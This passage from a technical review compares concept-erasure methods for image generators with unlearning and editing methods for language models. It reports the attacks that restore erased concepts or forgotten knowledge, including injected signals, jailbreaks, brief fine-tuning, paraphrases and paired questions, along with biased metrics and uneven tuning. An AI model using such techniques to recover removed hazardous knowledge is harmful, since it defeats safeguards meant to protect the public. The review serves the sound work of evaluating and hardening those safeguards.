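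After UCE, this brought cats back in 76% of images, while random features brought them back in none. Across the six methods tested, objects and nudity often returned, particularly after edits to cross-attention, but most styles and copyrighted characters did not. Monet's style never returned and Pikachu returned in at most 25% of images, though Georges Seurat's style returned in 55% to 94%.

Shi and colleagues caution that the added signal comes from the original model, so the edited model may be building the concept from information in the signal. Some of the successes are only textures or parts that trigger the detector. The results are still evidence against the idea that UCE destroys the ability to draw a cat, since a fixed signal restored it without changing the weights. A failure to restore Monet is weaker evidence of removal, because another signal might have worked.

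### What removal costs

In Lu and colleagues' table, the methods that best resisted the probes also did the most damage to other concepts. After UCE, the model still drew 75% of those concepts recognizably. After gradient ascent or STEREO it drew only about 52%, a serious drawback in a product that has to draw everything else.

Methods that only avoid a concept can do considerable damage too. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six methods with 5,056 prompts that combine everyday objects with sizes, colors and materials. A model with "car" erased, for example, should no longer draw a red car but should still draw a bus. Accuracy on the concepts to be kept fell from 92% to 67% with UCE and to between 53% and 58% with the other five methods. Concepts closest to the erased one were affected most. The erased concept still appeared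 in 23% to 34% of images. After a broad category such as "vehicle" was erased, models often still drew its members, such as cars.

Erasing a concept can also damage dissimilar ones. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing the English springer, a breed of dog, harmed closely related concepts and left most others intact, but the model also got worse at drawing oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells). It had drawn each correctly only about 60% of the time before the erasure, so weakly learned concepts may be especially fragile.

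*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon et al., 2025) provides the most useful comparison for a simple baseline, which includes SLD, the selective form of negative guidance. The table covers nudity, violence and disturbing images. Its second column measures whether similar concepts survive, and lower is better in the other two. MACE edits cross-attention, as UCE does, but also adds fine-tuned matrices.

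| Method | Target in image | Similar concepts kept | Target under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.647 | 0.589 | 0.801 |
| SLD | 0.340 | 0.527 | 0.496 |
| ESD | 0.344 | 0.127 | 0.479 |
| UCE | 0.604 | 0.550 | 0.776 |
| Receler | 0.271 | 0.306 | 0.365 |
| MACE | 0.342 | 0.126 | 0.358 |

SLD suppressed the unwanted content as well as ESD did and was nearly as resistant to attack, while preserving far more similar concepts. Receler and MACE resisted attacks better but had clear drawbacks. SLD preserved some concepts much better than others. After Mickey Mouse was erased, it still drew Minnie Mouse 80% of the time, whereas ESD and UCE never did. After Van Gogh was erased, it kept Renoir only 10% of the time, against 90% for UCE. These percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests very small samples.

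Such comparisons are still unusual. *Beyond Text Prompts* criticizes most benchmarks for emphasizing the strength of erasure and hardly testing similar but distinct concepts. It also isn't always clear which concepts should survive erasure. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's, and a copyright holder might answer differently from a user.

### Hosted services and released weights

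If users of a hosted service can't get the model to generate a concept, it matters little whether the weights still contain it. Most of the probes above need access to the weights or to unfinished images, so guidance is often enough in this setting. SLD's results suggest that guidance can also do less damage than editing the weights, and the operator can adjust it without more training.

Jain and colleagues' jailbreak tests showed that the plain negative prompt is too weak for this if users are hostile. Operators of services that let users edit pictures should also check finished images, because a user who uploads part of an image supplies the kind of visual context that brought erased concepts back in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

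Users of released weights can switch guidance off, so a developer releasing a model needs to at least change its weights. But an edit that only teaches the model to avoid a concept may not last. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested six erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and MACE, and found that small further changes to the weights often restored the concept, much like the relearning tests on language models. Gradient ascent and STEREO look more promising for released weights, but nobody has shown that they remove the concept, and they make the image generator noticeably worse.

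## How do metrics and tuning decide which method wins?

The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two unlearning methods. Mekala and colleagues scored the same unlearned models in several ways on TOFU's 1% forget set. DPO toward "I don't know" beat NPO on forget quality and gave more sensible replies. They also ran a gibberish detector over the replies and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare its ratings with those for the retrained model. NPO passed this test (p = 0.44), but DPO failed (p = 0.0000066). The DPO model's refusals were readable, but the detector evidently rated them differently from ordinary answers.

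### Editors that have to finish their own answers

Editing papers have long measured edit success with teacher forcing, in which the scoring program supplies the correct earlier tokens before the model predicts the next one. For a question $x$, an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and edited weights $\theta'$, the score is the share of tokens predicted correctly:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_v \pi_{\theta'}(v|x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) = y_j\Big].$$

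Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested editors without teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens as it predicts each new one. One of their edits should make a model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics. If the name is three tokens and the edited model would begin with "Marie", teacher forcing counts one error and supplies "Wilhelm". The model then predicts "Conrad" and "Röntgen" correctly, for a score of 2/3. A model generating freely has to continue from "Marie", probably with "Curie", and gets no tokens right.

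Teacher forcing also ends the answer after three tokens, the length of the correct answer, so the score doesn't reflect what the model would generate after that. In the experiment, an edited model gave Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it. Other models added irrelevant or false statements after the correct answer.

Stopping the output early raises scores far more than supplying the correct tokens does. If a model gets every token right under teacher forcing and always picks the most probable token, it will produce the same answer on its own. On 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B, FT-M scored 100% with and without teacher forcing, and ROME dropped only from 98.5% to 96.7%. When the models could also continue to a natural stopping point, with GPT-4o mini judging the answers, FT-M fell from 100% to 20.2% and ROME from 95.4% to 47.8%. Adding a task instruction to the prompt brought FT-M to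 52.8% and ROME to 55.6%. Part of the drop depends on how strict the judge is, since an output that repeats Röntgen's name five times still gives the user the correct answer.

The full evaluation combines the instruction, free generation and a language model as judge. Yang, Sun and colleagues applied it to QAEdit, a benchmark they built from three standard question-answering datasets, and edited only answers the model had got wrong. On Llama-2-7B, six editors averaged 38.5% edit success, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. The table gives edit success percentages for Llama-3-8B.

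| Editor | One edit, teacher forcing | One edit, full evaluation | 1,000 edits in sequence, full evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 56.0 | 22.9 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 7.2 |

With teacher forcing, all five editors score within nine points of one another. Under the full evaluation, GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, drops from second place to last. ROME and MEMIT overtake fine-tuning on single edits, but fine-tuning is well ahead after 1,000 edits in sequence. Averaged over three models, FT-M reached 40.5% in the sequential test, while the other editors averaged about 3%. However, the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B was unusable after those edits, scoring only 0.4% on unrelated questions.

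### Combined and altered questions

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that unlearning benchmarks are weak measures of progress. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% measured forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions. A method can pass such a test by learning to tell the two sets apart.

They therefore put two TOFU questions in each prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. In their example, the retrained model got the forgotten author wrong and named the retained one correctly. IDK fine-tuning, which the paper labels DPO, tended to refuse the whole prompt. It scored high on the retained question alone but much lower when that question was paired. ECO, which trains a classifier to recognize forget-set queries, showed the same drop, although in one printed example it made the opposite mistake and answered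 both questions.

Gradient ascent scored about the same on retained questions whether or not the questions were paired, though it started from a lower score. Pairing therefore removes much of the refusal baseline's apparent advantage. But the comparison scored only the retained answers, so it doesn't establish whether gradient ascent also withheld the answers it was meant to forget.

RMU failed a similar test. Thaker, Hu and colleagues took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the unlearning documents. The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the changed questions, presumably because the odd option was easy to rule out. RMU lost about 28 points across MMLU and ended up close to guessing. That drop is much larger than RMU's 7.4-point MMLU lead over refusal training in Łucki and colleagues' experiment. Refusal training might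 do just as badly on the changed questions, but Thaker, Hu and colleagues didn't test it.

Rewording a question can also bring back forgotten answers. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which simple paraphrases raised unlearned models' scores as much as tenfold.

Some methods rely on quirks of the test software instead of the subject being tested. The program that runs WMDP and MMLU puts a sentence naming the topic before each question. Many MMLU topic names include the word "college", while the WMDP names don't. The classifier in the first version of ECO relied on this difference, and when Thaker, Hu and colleagues removed the sentence, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than chance. The search for author names that works so well on TOFU exploits a similar regularity.

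### One framework for methods and metrics

Results from different papers can be hard to compare even when the method has the same name. Dorna and colleagues point out that the formula for NPO differs between the implementations for TOFU and MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books. They put nine unlearning algorithms, including IDK fine-tuning and DPO toward refusals, into one software framework and connected them to TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

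They then compared eight methods on ten metrics. SimNPO ranked first overall, but they warn that the ranking procedure has limitations. Any overall rank depends on which metrics it includes and how it combines them, so this result suggests that SimNPO is a strong competitor but is weaker evidence that it is the best method.

Dorna and colleagues also tested the metrics themselves. They trained 30 models on the facts in TOFU's 10% forget set, presented in different formats and wordings, and another 30 without those facts. If a metric $m$ measures knowledge, it should score the first group higher. They measured this with

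$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\big[m(\text{model with the facts}) > m(\text{model without them})\big],$$

ignoring ties, for one model drawn at random from each group. A perfect metric scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. ROUGE, the measure of word overlap used in many TOFU comparisons, scored 0.79, so it puts about a fifth of such pairs in the wrong order. A model without the facts can still earn a high ROUGE score by matching the parts of the answer that don't contain the fact.

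A second test checked whether a verdict of successful unlearning remains true after researchers train the model on the forgotten facts again. ROUGE scored only 0.48 out of 1, because many models that had passed according to ROUGE relearned the facts faster than a model that had never seen them. Its score was higher, at 0.93, when the researchers stored the weights at lower numerical precision. These figures come from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that learned the facts by fine-tuning, so they may not hold for hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

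### How unequal tuning produces a winner

A common framework doesn't ensure equal tuning. Suppose a paper runs a baseline once at its default learning rate and tries 20 settings for its own method. Imagine that both methods have a true score of 50 at every setting, with random variation between runs that has a standard deviation of 2 points. The baseline's single run will average 50. The best of the 20 runs will average

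$$50 + 1.87 \times 2 \approx 53.7,$$

because the largest of 20 normally distributed values lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average. The new method appears almost four points better without having any advantage. Rerunning its best setting with new random seeds, on questions not used for the search, removes this bias.

Running the baseline at the default learning rate introduces another bias, which reruns don't remove. Developers usually chose that rate for a different model, dataset or loss. If the baseline would score 50 at a suitable rate but scores 42 at the default, the comparison overstates the new method's advantage by eight points.

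Giving every method the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair either. When Yang, Sun and colleagues varied the number of edits per batch, MEMIT did best with all the edits in one batch, while FT-M did best with one edit at a time. Any shared batch size would therefore put at least one of them at a disadvantage. The training order that Yang, Tang and colleagues corrected had similarly held back fine-tuning baselines, because it came with the software and few people thought of it as a setting.

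### Forgotten knowledge supplied in the prompt

Someone who asked for their data to be deleted may later paste a document about themselves into the prompt and ask about it. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* with TOFU's 5% forget set, asking each question once on its own and once with the correct answer given as context. The table shows the fraction of answers that a language model judged correct. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the words to be forgotten.

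| Method | Gemma-2B: no context | Gemma-2B: answer in prompt | Qwen3-8B: no context | Qwen3-8B: answer in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

RMU is the best method when the prompt doesn't supply the forget-set information but the worst when it does, because it scrambles the model's hidden states for that text whether the model recalls it or reads it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in Circuit Breaking. Peng and colleagues also tested DPO toward refusals, and Qwen lost much of its ability to use this information from the prompt, so refusal training doesn't avoid the problem.

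Their remedy is to add the following term to the loss, with weight $\lambda_c$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,c)}\Big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|q,c)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|q,c)\big)\Big],$$

where $q$ is a forget-set question and $c$ the context containing its answer. The term penalizes departures from the original model's predictions when the answer is in the prompt. With it, RMU scored 0.99 on Gemma and 0.97 on Qwen with context, and still only 0.01 on both without context.

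Tuning was unequal in this comparison because Peng and colleagues searched six values of $\lambda_c$ but kept the original methods at TOFU's published settings, apart from longer training. Picking the best of six values could not explain RMU's improvement from 0.00 to 0.99, but it could easily explain UNDIAL's gain on Qwen, from 0.97 to 0.98.

In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) examine a different kind of context, the purpose of a request. Their benchmark has 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless requests covering 68 concepts. One cybersecurity pair contrasts a request for a script that steals user data with a question about protecting such data. They fine-tuned models on answers to both kinds of request, then tried to make the models unlearn only the harmful answers. GPT-5.4 rated the replies from 0 to 1 for harmfulness and helpfulness, and the separation score is helpfulness minus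 harmfulness.

| Model | Llama-3.1-8B: harmfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: helpfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: separation | Qwen2.5-3B: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Trained on harmless answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuned on refusals and harmless answers | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
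| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Gradient difference | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The refusal-trained model has the best separation of any model except the one that never saw the harmful answers, while the RMU and SimNPO models are more helpful. But the comparison is unfair to the unlearning methods. Kale and Harris concede that the refusal model had extra training examples. More importantly, it started from the untouched model, so it never learned the harmful answers that the other methods had to remove. A fair test would apply refusal training to the same fine-tuned model that the unlearning methods started from.

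Even the weighting of the concepts can change the order of the methods. On Qwen2.5-3B, RMU leads SimNPO by 0.26 to 0.25 when every query counts equally, but SimNPO leads by 0.32 to 0.30 when every concept counts equally. These gaps are too small to justify ranking the two. Kale and Harris also left the unlearning methods' settings mostly untuned, though they chose RMU's layer with a small search.

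### A worked comparison

Suppose a team wants to know whether X, its method for unlearning hazardous biology from an open chat model, beats simple alternatives. The baselines should include DPO toward refusals, IDK fine-tuning with answer preservation, an instruction in the prompt, and a trained filter. The team should also compare X with the specialized methods RMU and NPO. Every trained method, including the filter, uses the same hazardous and harmless biology papers and the same questions generated from them, and none trains on WMDP questions.

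Each method gets 20 trials. For the methods that change weights, a trial is one combination of learning rate, retain weight, training length and the method's own strength setting, such as $\beta$ for DPO. A trial is one wording for the instruction, and one combination of training settings and blocking threshold for the filter. The team chooses a setting for each method using half of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions, reruns it with three new seeds and reports results on the other half. A score near 25% on that half has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one method is better.

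The team should compare how much general ability methods preserve at the same level of forgetting, because methods that forget less usually preserve more. To measure forgetting, it removes the answer options and counts how many written replies contain the correct answer, since ranking the answer letters ignores refusals. If the untouched model answers 60% of the questions correctly, the team might require each method to reduce that to 6% or less. For each method, it then chooses the setting that preserves the most general ability within that limit. A method fails if none of its settings meets the limit, however much general ability it preserves.

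For example, suppose X and refusal training both score 54% on MMLU at the 6% level and 57% at a more lenient 15% level. A paper that reported X at 15% and refusal training at 6% would show X ahead by three points, even though the two methods are tied at both levels.

MMLU alone isn't enough to measure what the model keeps. The team should also ask harmless biology questions that need written answers, combine harmless and hazardous questions in one prompt, and add a virus name as a wrong option in ordinary questions. It should also put a harmless virology abstract in the prompt and ask a question about it. The team should keep at least one question format out of tuning, as Thaker, Hu and colleagues recommend.

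Several controls help to interpret the scores:

- The untouched model takes every test, which shows whether a changed question is simply harder.
- A copy trained only on the retain data shows the effect of that extra training.
- Another copy uses X to forget a harmless subject, such as astronomy. If its score on hazardous biology also drops, X is damaging the model more generally.
- A model that never saw the hazardous material, together with a counterpart that did, shows how much apparent recovery comes from retraining alone.

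The team checks for removal by retraining each unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others, as Deeb and Roger did. The instruction and filter don't need this test because they leave the facts in the original weights. The table gives the main outcomes at the chosen level of forgetting.

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| X preserves more than every baseline, and retraining restores no more than in the never-trained control | X is the best choice tested, with good but incomplete evidence of removal |
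| X preserves more, but retraining restores the knowledge | X suppresses more precisely, which is useful for a hosted model but offers little protection once the weights are public |
| A baseline matches X, and retraining restores the knowledge after both | There is no measured reason to prefer X, so cost should decide |
| A baseline matches X, but only X resists retraining | X has an advantage for released weights, but not for a hosted model facing ordinary questions |
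| A baseline preserves more than X, but only X resists retraining | The baseline is better for a hosted model, while released weights may justify X's extra damage |
| X leads when the team ranks the letters, but not on written answers | The answer format produced the lead |
| Forgetting astronomy lowers the hazardous score about as much | The low score reflects general damage, so it isn't evidence of targeted forgetting |
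| The differences are no larger than those between seeds | The study can't rank the methods |
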